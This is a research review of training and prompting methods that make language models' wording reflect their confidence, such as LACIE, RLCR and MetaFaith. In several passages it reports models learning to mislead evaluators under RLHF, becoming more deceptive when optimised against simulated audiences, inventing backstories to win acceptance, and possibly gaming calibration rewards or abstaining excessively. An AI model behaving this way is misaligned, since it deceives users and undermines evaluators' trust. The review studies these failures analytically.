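Human raters and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower even when the doubt is justified. One way to correct this is to base a model's reward jointly on whether its answer is right and whether its wording would lead a listener to believe it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues do this with LACIE (Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence), which uses a second language model as the listener. The simulated listener receives nearly the whole reply, so it can respond to tone, detail and backstories as well as explicit confidence markers.

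### From ten answers to a preference

The researchers took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and sampled ten answers to each from the Mistral 7B base model. They prompted the model to write one or two sentences that reflected how confident it was and why it believed its answer. They then used a second prompt to extract the short final answer, such as a film title, and counted it as correct if it exactly matched an accepted answer.

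Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced the short answer with a placeholder and showed the rest of the reply to the listener, another copy of Mistral 7B. They prompted it to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to accept an answer if it sounded confident. They had to hide the answer because Mistral otherwise accepted most of what it had written.

The listener gave each reply a probability of acceptance. The researchers counted a reply as accepted if that probability was above 0.66, the median in the training data, and ranked the four possible outcomes:

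right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

The worst outcome is for a reader to believe a wrong answer, which is more serious than doubting a right one because a reader who doubts can still look the answer up.

Finally, the researchers trained the model on pairs of these replies with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses only which reply in each pair is preferred, so they didn't have to decide how much worse one outcome is than another.

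Suppose the ten replies to the Pfeiffer question include these four, with invented listener probabilities.

| Reply | Probability of acceptance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "It was *Batman Returns*. I remember seeing it on the big screen." | 0.85 | Wrong, accepted |
| "Maybe a Batman film, but I'm not too sure." | 0.30 | Wrong, rejected |
| "I think it might be *Dangerous Minds*." | 0.45 | Right, rejected |
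| "*Dangerous Minds*. The song is on its soundtrack." | 0.80 | Right, accepted |

Training on the two Batman replies as a DPO pair makes the hesitant one more probable and the firm one less probable. Both are wrong, so the pair mainly trains the model to sound less sure. In the *Dangerous Minds* pair, the firm reply is the preferred one, so that pair trains the model to sound more sure.

The ranking also places the hesitant Batman reply, which is wrong, above the hesitant *Dangerous Minds* reply, which is odd because the right title would be more useful to a reader. The ranking produces five kinds of pair, and the researchers used 2,757 of each, so a fifth of the 13,785 training pairs favoured a hesitant wrong answer over a hesitant right one. In principle, a model could satisfy the ranking by giving hesitant wrong answers even when it could answer correctly.

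The cut-off also treats a reply that the listener accepts with a probability of 0.67 the same as one accepted at 0.99, so the ranking does not train the model to distinguish being fairly sure from being certain.

### Results for base and chat models

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained the base and chat (instruction-tuned) versions of three models. For comparison, they also ran DPO on correctness alone, always preferring a right answer to a wrong one and ignoring the listener. The AUC in the table measures how well the listener's probability of accepting an answer separated right answers from wrong ones on 1,000 new questions.

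| Model | No further training | Correctness only | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The base models' wording was little better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. LACIE raised their AUC by 0.21 on average and beat training on correctness alone by 0.13. It also reduced their average calibration error (ECE) from 0.20 to 0.13.

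The gains for chat models were smaller and less consistent. LACIE raised their AUC by 0.13 on average, but Llama 3 8B's AUC was only 0.01 higher with LACIE than with training on correctness alone. With either method, 70% of the answers the listener accepted from that model were right. But the listener accepted 83% of the model's right answers after LACIE training, compared with 56% after training on correctness alone.

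For some models, asking for a numerical confidence worked nearly as well as LACIE. With a prompt from earlier work, the stated numbers gave an AUC of 0.73 for Mistral 7B and 0.69 for Llama 3 70B, close to LACIE's results for the Mistral base model and the larger Llama chat model. However, the numbers clustered near 0% and 100%, and they measure only the confidence a model states outright.

For the Mistral base model, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also report the listener's decisions, averaged over three training runs.

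| Training | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 250 | 115 |
| Correctness only | 258 | 139 | 286 |
| LACIE | 252 | 109 | 173 |

LACIE reduced the number of accepted wrong answers by 141, but training on correctness alone reduced it by 111, with about the same number of right answers accepted. By this count, the listener contributed a modest further reduction. LACIE also increased the number of rejected right answers from 115 to 173, a rise of 50%, though the paper gives it as about 34%.

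### More abstention

The trained models also declined to answer more often. On average, base models gave no usable answer to 9% of questions before training, 10% after training on correctness alone, and 31% after LACIE. Among the chat models, Mistral abstained on 29% of questions after LACIE, but the two Llamas abstained on less than 9%. None of the training examples was an abstention, so the models seem to have extended what they learned about hedging to declining to answer.

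Abstention followed internal confidence to some extent. The researchers had the original Mistral model answer 200 questions 40 times each. The trained model had abstained on half of these questions, and the original model gave a wider variety of answers to that half, a sign that it had been less confident about them.

Even so, the base models lost many correct answers by abstaining. The last two columns of the table below combine the abstention rates with the original models' accuracy on the same questions.

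| Base model | Abstained after LACIE | Original accuracy on those questions | Right answers given up, per 100 questions | Wrong or missing answers replaced, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 33% | 8 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 36% | 13 | 23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 33% | 47% | 15 | 17 |

Mistral avoided about two errors for each right answer it gave up, while the largest model gave up nearly one right answer for each error it avoided. The training data may explain the difference. The paper describes the ten sampled answers as coming from Mistral 7B in all experiments, so the larger model may have learned to express doubt on questions that a much smaller model gets wrong.

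When the trained models answered, they were about as accurate as before. Mistral's accuracy on the questions it attempted went from 59% to 60%, and the Llama 3 70B base model's went from 66% to 69%. Training on correctness alone raised the Llama model's accuracy to 78%, so rewarding good wording may have limited the gain in accuracy.

There was a similar trade-off on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Separate judge models scored Mistral's answers for truthfulness and informativeness.

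| Training | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Correctness only | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| LACIE | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The model had trained only on trivia questions, so its new habits carried over to a different kind of question. Answers like "I don't know" usually score zero for informativeness. Since informativeness fell by 0.09, abstentions can account for only about a third of the 0.28 gain in truthfulness. Hedging may explain some of the rest, if the judge was more lenient towards false claims that the model no longer asserted outright.

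### From school memories to "Duh"

The researchers labelled the confidence cues in a sample of 100 examples without knowing which model had written each answer. After LACIE training, Mistral hedged more when it was wrong and sometimes declined to answer, which the original model never did in this sample. It also gave slightly more detail in right answers and less in wrong ones, so detail became a somewhat better sign that an answer was right.

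Training could also make the tone of correct answers more authoritative, sometimes to the point of rudeness. Before training, Mistral supported its correct answer about Pearl Harbor with an invented memory of school. Afterwards, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100%, and offered the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Other confident answers stressed how easy the question was. The listener was told to judge only whether an answer sounded confident, so training did not penalize condescension. The researchers acknowledge that users may find it off-putting.

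The model also kept inventing backstories after training. LACIE can make them rarer in wrong answers, but a made-up memory attached to a right answer makes the listener more likely to accept that answer, which the ranking rewards. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that the same method of building pairs could penalise such stories, but they did not try it.

These changes appeared on test questions that came with the same prompt used in training, which asked the model to reflect its confidence. The study doesn't show whether a LACIE-trained model would hedge in an ordinary conversation without that prompt, where models rarely hedge.

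### The test with human listeners

All the AUC figures depend on one simulated listener, a Mistral model that labelled the training pairs, helped select which version of each trained model to keep, and scored the final results. A speaker could therefore do well by adapting to that listener's peculiarities. A test with people was the main safeguard against this.

The researchers chose 100 trivia questions, half of which the Mistral base model had answered correctly, and collected answers from that model before and after LACIE training. Five American crowdworkers imagined that the answers came from a teammate in a trivia game and accepted or rejected each one. The researchers left out answers to questions the workers already knew.

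| | Before LACIE | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged | 79 | 78 |
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |

False acceptances fell by 47%, while the number of true acceptances fell by only one. Each column had 37 right answers, so people accepted 84% of right answers and 76% of the rest before training, and 81% and 41% afterwards. They went from barely distinguishing the two to distinguishing them fairly well.

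The drop in false acceptances is statistically significant, but there were only five annotators, and different annotators judged the two models' answers. If those who saw the trained model's answers were more skeptical, the comparison would overstate LACIE's effect. The evidence that training didn't reduce acceptance of correct answers is even weaker, because a test with 37 correct answers from each model could easily miss a drop of ten percentage points.

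Some of the improvement may also have come from abstention. The trained model declined about a quarter of ordinary trivia questions, and a reply such as "I don't know" gives people no answer to accept. The paper doesn't count abstentions separately in the human test, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 32 to 17 came from better wording and how much from fewer answers.

The test with people also covered only one small base model, whereas most users talk to chat models. As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the test on that model or newer ones.

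### How closely the listener resembles a reader

If a simulated listener responds to the wrong cues, LACIE will train the speaker to produce them. Wang and Hu (2026) compared language models with 50 people from a later experiment by Zhou and colleagues in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* As in that team's first test with the fictional agent Marvin, participants saw only the beginning of a reply and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The questions covered five subjects, and the ranges below show how reliance varied among them.

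| Wording | People relied on it | Mistral 7B relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ("I'm certain it's") | 83–90% | 8–30% |
| Moderate ("I think it's") | 50–60% | 3–26% |
| Weak ("I'm not sure it's") | 6–15% | 0–5% |

This was the chat version of Mistral 7B, and its rates differed from people's by 38 percentage points on average. The closest match was Phi 3.5 mini, another small model, when the prompts described different kinds of user, but its rates still differed from people's by 20 points.

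LACIE is partly protected from this problem because it sets the cut-off at the listener's median. A listener that trusts everything too little will still accept about half of the replies, so the training depends on whether it ranks them as people would. Mistral relied more on strong wording than on weak wording in every subject, as people did.

But it also relied less on answers about mathematics and algebra than on most answers about philosophy, religion and law, whereas people tended to do the reverse. LACIE applies the same cut-off to every question, so a listener with this bias would reject too many answers in some subjects and accept too many in others.

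Judging how sure a sentence sounds may be easier for a model than predicting whether a person would rely on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings in Gani and colleagues' study closely matched human ratings of short hedged answers, and LACIE's prompt concerns confident phrasing rather than the choice between relying on an answer and looking it up. Results on one task may therefore be weak evidence about the other. Mistral 7B is also a much weaker judge than Gemini.

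The choice of listener affects the result. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained the Mistral base model with Llama 3 8B as the listener, its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.65, compared with 0.74 using the Mistral listener. Switching to the Llama listener reduced the improvement by nearly half, although they call LACIE robust to this choice.

### Whether the method teaches persuasion

A model trained to win acceptance might learn to persuade people of anything, true or false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that ordinary RLHF already has this effect. People had three to ten minutes to check each answer, and RLHF made the model better at convincing them without making it better at the tasks. Their approval rate for wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

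Training models to win over simulated audiences can make them more deceptive. El and Zou (2025) optimised models this way in *Moloch's Bargain*. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful.

LACIE differs because acceptance counts against a wrong answer. The rubric that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed their human annotators puts numbers on the ranking. It gives 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −0.5 for rejecting a right one and −1 for accepting a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, and readers accept it only when it sounds sure, the expected scores are

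sounding sure: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

sounding unsure: (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p

Sounding sure is better only when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. If acceptance alone earned points, sounding sure would be better at any value of p. DPO used only the order of the outcomes, so 57% is not LACIE's actual threshold, but the ranking also discourages sounding sure when p is low.

The penalty works only to the extent that the model can distinguish its likely errors from its correct answers. Suppose a model is right 76% of the time but cannot make this distinction at all. Under the rubric, always sounding sure would earn an average of 0.52 points per answer, while always sounding unsure would lose 0.14, so the model would score highest by stating every answer confidently, including the wrong ones.

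The penalty also applies only to the final answer. In one of the paper's examples, the original Mistral model correctly names "Upside Down" as the US number one from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, then wrongly says that two other singles also reached number one. The researchers label this reply correct and confident. In training, a reply like this would count as correct and accepted, which is the best outcome, and the false details could have helped persuade the listener to accept it.

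LACIE also needs an answer key to determine which acceptances to penalise. Trivia datasets have one, but many questions that people ask chatbots have no agreed answer that a developer could check automatically. Training with the listener but without the key would reward acceptance alone, as in El and Zou's experiments.

### Other uses of a listener

A closely related method asks the listener for a probability. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help a reader answer a later question. They first sampled many paragraphs on a topic and had another model summarise them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the samples named one band as the answer, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. They fine-tuned the model on these summaries, then used reinforcement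 learning with a simulated reader and the reward

reward = log(probability the reader gives to the true answer)

The model's reward is −0.22 when the reader gives the truth a probability of 0.8, −1.20 when the probability is 0.3, and −3.00 when it is 0.05. Misleading a reader therefore brings a large penalty, as in LACIE, but the reward also distinguishes a fairly sure reader from a certain one. The expected reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the actual chances.

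People who read the paragraphs made better-calibrated predictions than people who read the output of a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their predictions were at least as accurate. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew. With simulated readers, the improvement extended to science questions and to biographies, a task the model had not been trained on.

Some of the model's accuracy on biographies came from vagueness, though. Band and colleagues found that it made more imprecise claims that still counted as correct. In one biography, it was "certain" only that a Formula One designer had made a profound impact on the sport.

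More recent methods use listeners to improve reasoning. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), a model predicts which of two images people prefer, and a listener reads its reasoning without the final choice. Apart from a formatting check, the reward is

reward = 0.5 × (1 if the choice is right) + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5)

where p is the probability the listener gives to the correct image. A right choice with reasoning that brings the listener to 0.9 earns 0.70, and a right choice with unconvincing reasoning earns 0.50. A wrong choice whose reasoning misleads the listener earns nothing, but neither does one that leaves the listener undecided, so this reward lacks LACIE's extra penalty for errors that convince.

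*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) rewards a speaker model when several listener models, given the first part of its reasoning, continue it to the same answer. This encourages reasoning that others can follow. But the agreement reward doesn't depend on the answer being right, so on its own it would also favour clear reasoning that leads every listener to the same wrong answer.

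Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal later trained models as listeners in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). Training a model only to resist wrong answers left it unwilling to accept right ones, and training it only to accept right answers generally made it easier to mislead. Training on both worked best. A simulated listener therefore needs practice with both kinds of answer, or it may learn to reject or accept answers regardless of whether they are right.

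Other recent training methods don't use a simulated listener. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) reward a model for stating a confidence score that fits the outcome. These methods don't depend on a simulated listener resembling a real one, but their confidence reward covers only the score, so it doesn't discourage an authoritative tone or an invented backstory in the surrounding text.

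## Matching wording to internal confidence

LACIE needs an answer key because it rewards wording whose confidence matches whether the answer is correct. Yona, Geva and Matias argue instead for faithful wording, which matches the model's internal confidence and so needs no answer key. They begin with the drawback of the obvious alternative, which is to decline whenever the answer might be wrong.

### The cost of abstaining

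Abstaining loses right answers as well as wrong ones because models cannot fully separate the two. Yona and colleagues' simulated model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If the 5% counts only the answers the model still gives, it withholds 390 right answers out of every 1,000 answers to avoid about 231 wrong ones.

Few developers accept that trade-off. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most leading models rarely decline to answer and make many errors, while the more reliable ones decline far more often. Yona and colleagues attribute most past gains in factual accuracy to models storing more facts rather than getting better at detecting which facts they lack. They also cite work in which training taught models to report their deliberate safety violations but not their false statements.

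Hedging avoids the choice between answering firmly and staying silent. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, declining to give them withholds 60 right answers, and stating them all firmly misleads the reader 40 times. Hedging them appropriately gives the reader all 100 answers and a reason to check them. Yona and colleagues would therefore reserve "hallucination" for confident errors and treat a hedged error as a hypothesis. A developer could exploit that definition, since a model that hedged everything would have a hallucination rate of zero.

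The benefit of hedging also depends on what readers do with a hedged answer. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia experiment, people relied on hedged answers only about 10% of the time, so a correct answer with a hedge helped them little more than no answer. Outside a game, though, readers can look up a hedged answer, which is usually quicker than starting from nothing, so hedging helps most when answers are easy to check.

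Models that can search the web still need a signal of their internal confidence. Yona and colleagues argue that such a model must judge when its own knowledge is good enough, and how far to trust a retrieved page that contradicts it.

### Prompting

The simplest way to get a model's wording to match its internal confidence is to ask for this in the prompt. Liu and colleagues first tried 12 prompting strategies, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, on three sets of factual questions. The best strategy raised average cMFG, the binned faithfulness score, by at most about 0.08 over a simple request to express uncertainty.

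The paper's own method, MetaFaith, has a strong model write a system instruction, which the chatbot reads before the user's message. The most effective version describes the chatbot as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. MetaFaith requires no training, and its main drawback is a longer prompt. Accuracy stayed roughly the same. The table gives cMFG on PopQA, a dataset that includes many little-known facts. It shows a range where instructions written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave different averages.

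| Model | No request | Simple request | Hedging language only | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

When Liu and colleagues removed the language about self-awareness, between half and three-quarters of the gain over the simple request remained. Much of the improvement may therefore come from showing the model how to hedge, although they call the self-awareness language "a crucial component".

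A more serious problem with these scores is that putting the same middling hedge on every answer would earn 0.75 on cMFG, as high as anything in the table, despite being uninformative. Rank correlation would reveal this. Liu and colleagues report it for the simpler prompts, where it was mostly weak, but they judged MetaFaith by cMFG and accuracy.

People preferred MetaFaith's replies to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons, and the annotators agreed closely with one another. This is good evidence that the hedging reads better, but not that it helps readers spot wrong answers.

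### Fine-tuning on the model's own disagreements

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hedge its own answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and counted how many of the other nine contradicted each answer. They used this count to choose a hedge from a table based on studies of how people interpret such phrases, added the hedge to the answer, and fine-tuned the model on the results.

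Suppose four of the ten answers to the Pfeiffer question name *Batman Returns*. Each of those four agrees with three of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.33, which corresponds in the table to "It is somewhat doubtful that the film was *Batman Returns*." The other six answers also stay in the training data, with their own hedges. Because every sampled answer keeps its share of the data, training should change how the model words its answers without changing which answers it tends to give.

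These are the results for OLMo 2 13B, an open model, when a second model worked the hedges into the sentences.

| Questions | cMFG before | cMFG after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.78 | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.76 | 44.7% | 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.77 | 66.1% | 65.7% |

Asking the original model to express uncertainty raised cMFG only to about 0.6. The fine-tuned model's scores are barely above what uniform hedging would produce, but its hedges vary too much for uniform hedging to explain the scores. On PopQA, a third of its replies used "impossible" and fewer than 2% used "certain". Wording that varied at random would score about 0.67, so the model's hedges must follow its internal confidence to some extent.

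The loss of accuracy looks small compared with the original model's ordinary answers. It is larger compared with the original model's answers when asked to hedge, at 6.6 percentage points on Natural Questions. Eikema and colleagues counted a reply as right if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, which may have favoured hedged replies that mentioned several possibilities.

Generating the training data took 15 hours for two versions of the method, and fine-tuning one model took about two and a half hours on a single high-end GPU. The fine-tuned model hedges in its first reply, without repeated sampling.

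The tuned model's wording is misleading. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A reader would take this as evidence against Elsley, but it means only that the model seldom gave his name. On PopQA, the model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its replies. "I don't know, but possibly Bryan Elsley" would express similar doubt and still offer the name as a lead.

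The hedges can also go out of date, because they reflect the model's confidence when the researchers sampled it. If the model learned who directed the film in later training, "unlikely" would understate its confidence. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. A developer who kept training the model would have to keep regenerating the examples.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

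Reinforcement learning avoids fixed examples, since the model is rewarded for what it writes at each stage of training. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, called RLCR, has the model reason, answer and state a confidence score q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer at full confidence earns 1. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and only 0.01 at 10%.

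A model might be expected to game this by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated. It would gain nothing by doing so. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states that probability honestly, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which is always higher for the likelier answer, while the deliberate error earns 0. The logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, would not be safe here. An honest guess with a 30% chance would average 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the deliberate error would pay better.

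The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They also tested it on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | ECE, other datasets | AUC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
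| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point compared with the ordinary reward, and its scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But on unfamiliar questions, the scores were still off by 0.21 on average. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did nearly as well on the original task, with an ECE of 0.07, but it doubled the number of models to run and transferred less well.

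This approach has a limit with newer reasoning models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied RLCR to Qwen3 8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and found that calibration improved during training but AUC did not. The three models they examined before training gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, and the pressure on each confidence score is proportional to how often the model already uses it, so a model that almost always outputs 0.9 gets little training on when to output 0.3.

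Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning beforehand that teaches the model to use the whole scale. They sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer the target

target = ½ × (share of the 50 that were right) + ½ × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if wrong)

If 20 of the 50 answers are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The researchers then sampled equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learned its confidence scores from all of these answers but its reasoning only from the right ones, so it would not learn to imitate mistakes.

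| Qwen3 8B | ECE, maths | AUC, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Accuracy was about two points higher than with RLCR alone, and CalibSFT also improved calibration with four other reinforcement learning methods. Both stages require an answer key, and CalibSFT also requires 50 samples per question.

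Wang and colleagues also tried the labels "low", "medium" and "high" in place of numbers. On mathematics, CalibSFT raised the labels' AUC from 0.74 to 0.80 but lowered ECE only from 0.18 to 0.16. A label after the answer is still a rating, and a model could put "low" under a thoroughly assertive explanation.

### Rewriting the answer afterwards

The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* leaves the model alone and edits its reply. In the version that worked best, the system samples 20 answers, groups those with the same meaning and takes a reply from the largest group. The size of that group gives a confidence c, which the system corrects with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known:

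corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(c) + b)

Here logit converts a probability to log-odds, σ converts log-odds back to a probability, and w and b are the two fitted numbers. For example, with w = 0.5 and b = −0.7, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.60 and 0.5 becomes 0.33. The system then looks up hedges that convey roughly the corrected confidence, and another language model rewrites the reply using them.

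Averaged over five models, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by 50% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, by 59% on a reading test and by 45% on TruthfulQA. When the researchers fitted the correction on one dataset and used it on another, the reductions ranged from 30% to 62%. An editing model followed the target confidence less closely when it received only that target, without the list of hedges, and had to find its own words.

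The evaluation is somewhat circular, because the three small models that rated the hedges for the list also scored the rewritten replies. The result shows that the system can produce wording that those models interpret as intended. People may interpret it differently, and Wang and Hu found that small models and people differed greatly in how much they relied on particular phrases. The method also requires far more computation per question than the others, because each reply involves 20 sampled answers and a rewrite.

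None of these four approaches has been shown to correct an authoritative tone or misleading detail. Liu and colleagues used a judge that looks mainly for hedges, Eikema and colleagues scored phrases, and the reinforcement learning studies scored ratings. The simulated readers of the rewritten replies saw the whole text, so tone could have affected their scores, but the original prompts asked for succinct answers that left little room for it. An answer with a misleading detail, such as "It was probably *Batman Returns*, which I remember seeing on the big screen", could pass all of these tests. Ji and colleagues' method of steering a model along an internal direction for doubt has also been tested only on hedging.

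### Indicators beside the answer

A developer can also leave the wording as it is and show confidence in the interface. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared with no indicator, source icons, a confidence label, bubble or percentage, or source icons and a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

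Among people who saw some indication of confidence, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong answers 3.62. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness, so an arbitrary signal shifted people's ratings about as much as correctness did, though both effects were small.

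The effect is much smaller than the 80-point difference between strengtheners and hedges in Zhou and colleagues' first experiment. Participants in that experiment saw only the opening of a reply, whereas these participants could read the whole answer. One of the indicators expressed doubt in the text itself, and the researchers found no clear sign that the effect of high or low confidence depended on the kind of indicator, so these results don't show that a label has less influence than firm wording.

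Warren and colleagues emphasize that the differences between indicators disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This is a weak criticism because indicators are meant to help people who don't know yet. A better test would match the indicator to the model's real confidence and show each person many answers, as Steyvers and colleagues' simulation of matched wording suggests.

In interviews, eight AI users disagreed about what a confidence figure meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how well the answer agreed with the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she would be less likely to check it herself. Some switched between meanings within a single interview.

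### Objections

Human raters tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and a company whose model hedges more may lose customers to one whose model doesn't. In response to the objection that users prefer decisive answers, Yona and colleagues say that they don't propose hedging in creative work, and that in a long answer a model can express doubt about just a single date or line of code. Users also seem to care more about uncertainty when the stakes are higher. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for games and role-play.

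Decisiveness can also reduce trust later. In the experiment, learning that an answer was wrong lowered trust by 1.42 points on a five-point scale, while learning that it was right raised trust by only 0.45. Trust also fell further on average after high-confidence indicators than after low-confidence ones, though partly because people who saw high confidence had more trust to lose.

OpenAI asks its models to admit doubt, but not very forcefully. The request is in the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, version 2.0 made "Express uncertainty" a guideline and "Do not lie" a user-level rule, and guidelines are easier to override. OpenAI also concedes in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

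Readers also interpret hedges differently. Models can adapt to whichever vocabulary a developer picks. When Eikema and colleagues replaced their hedges with another set, such as "good chance" for "quite likely", cMFG stayed about the same, at 0.80. They suggest that if a model were trained to output a number, that number could be translated into the phrases each user understands best. The rewriting method is less helpful because it looks for hedges that readers would disagree about roughly as much as they disagreed about the original reply, when a clearer hedge would serve them better.

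A model may also learn to hedge without drawing on its internal confidence. It could hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, and on many tests that would look like self-knowledge. Eikema and colleagues' results carried over to two other datasets, but those also consist of short factual questions, where the same shortcut might work. Researchers could check whether another model's confidence predicts the hedges just as well. If it does, the hedges probably reflect how hard the question looks rather than the model's own knowledge. A stronger test would raise and lower the model's internal confidence directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did, while keeping the question the same. If the hedges change, the shortcut can't be the explanation.

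The hardest objection to answer is that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong, as Eikema and colleagues acknowledge. Huang and colleagues' tests suggest that if instruction-tuned Mistral 7B's wording matched its probabilities, about one in four of its "certain" answers would mislead the reader. Yona and colleagues consider preserving the base model's better signal through later training an open problem.

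Developers can correct some of this excess confidence with an answer key, as RLCR and the rewriting method do, or perhaps by having the model rate its answer as if the user had written it. The wording would then be more calibrated than faithful. But a correction based on average error rates cannot identify a particular false belief that the model holds as firmly as its true ones.
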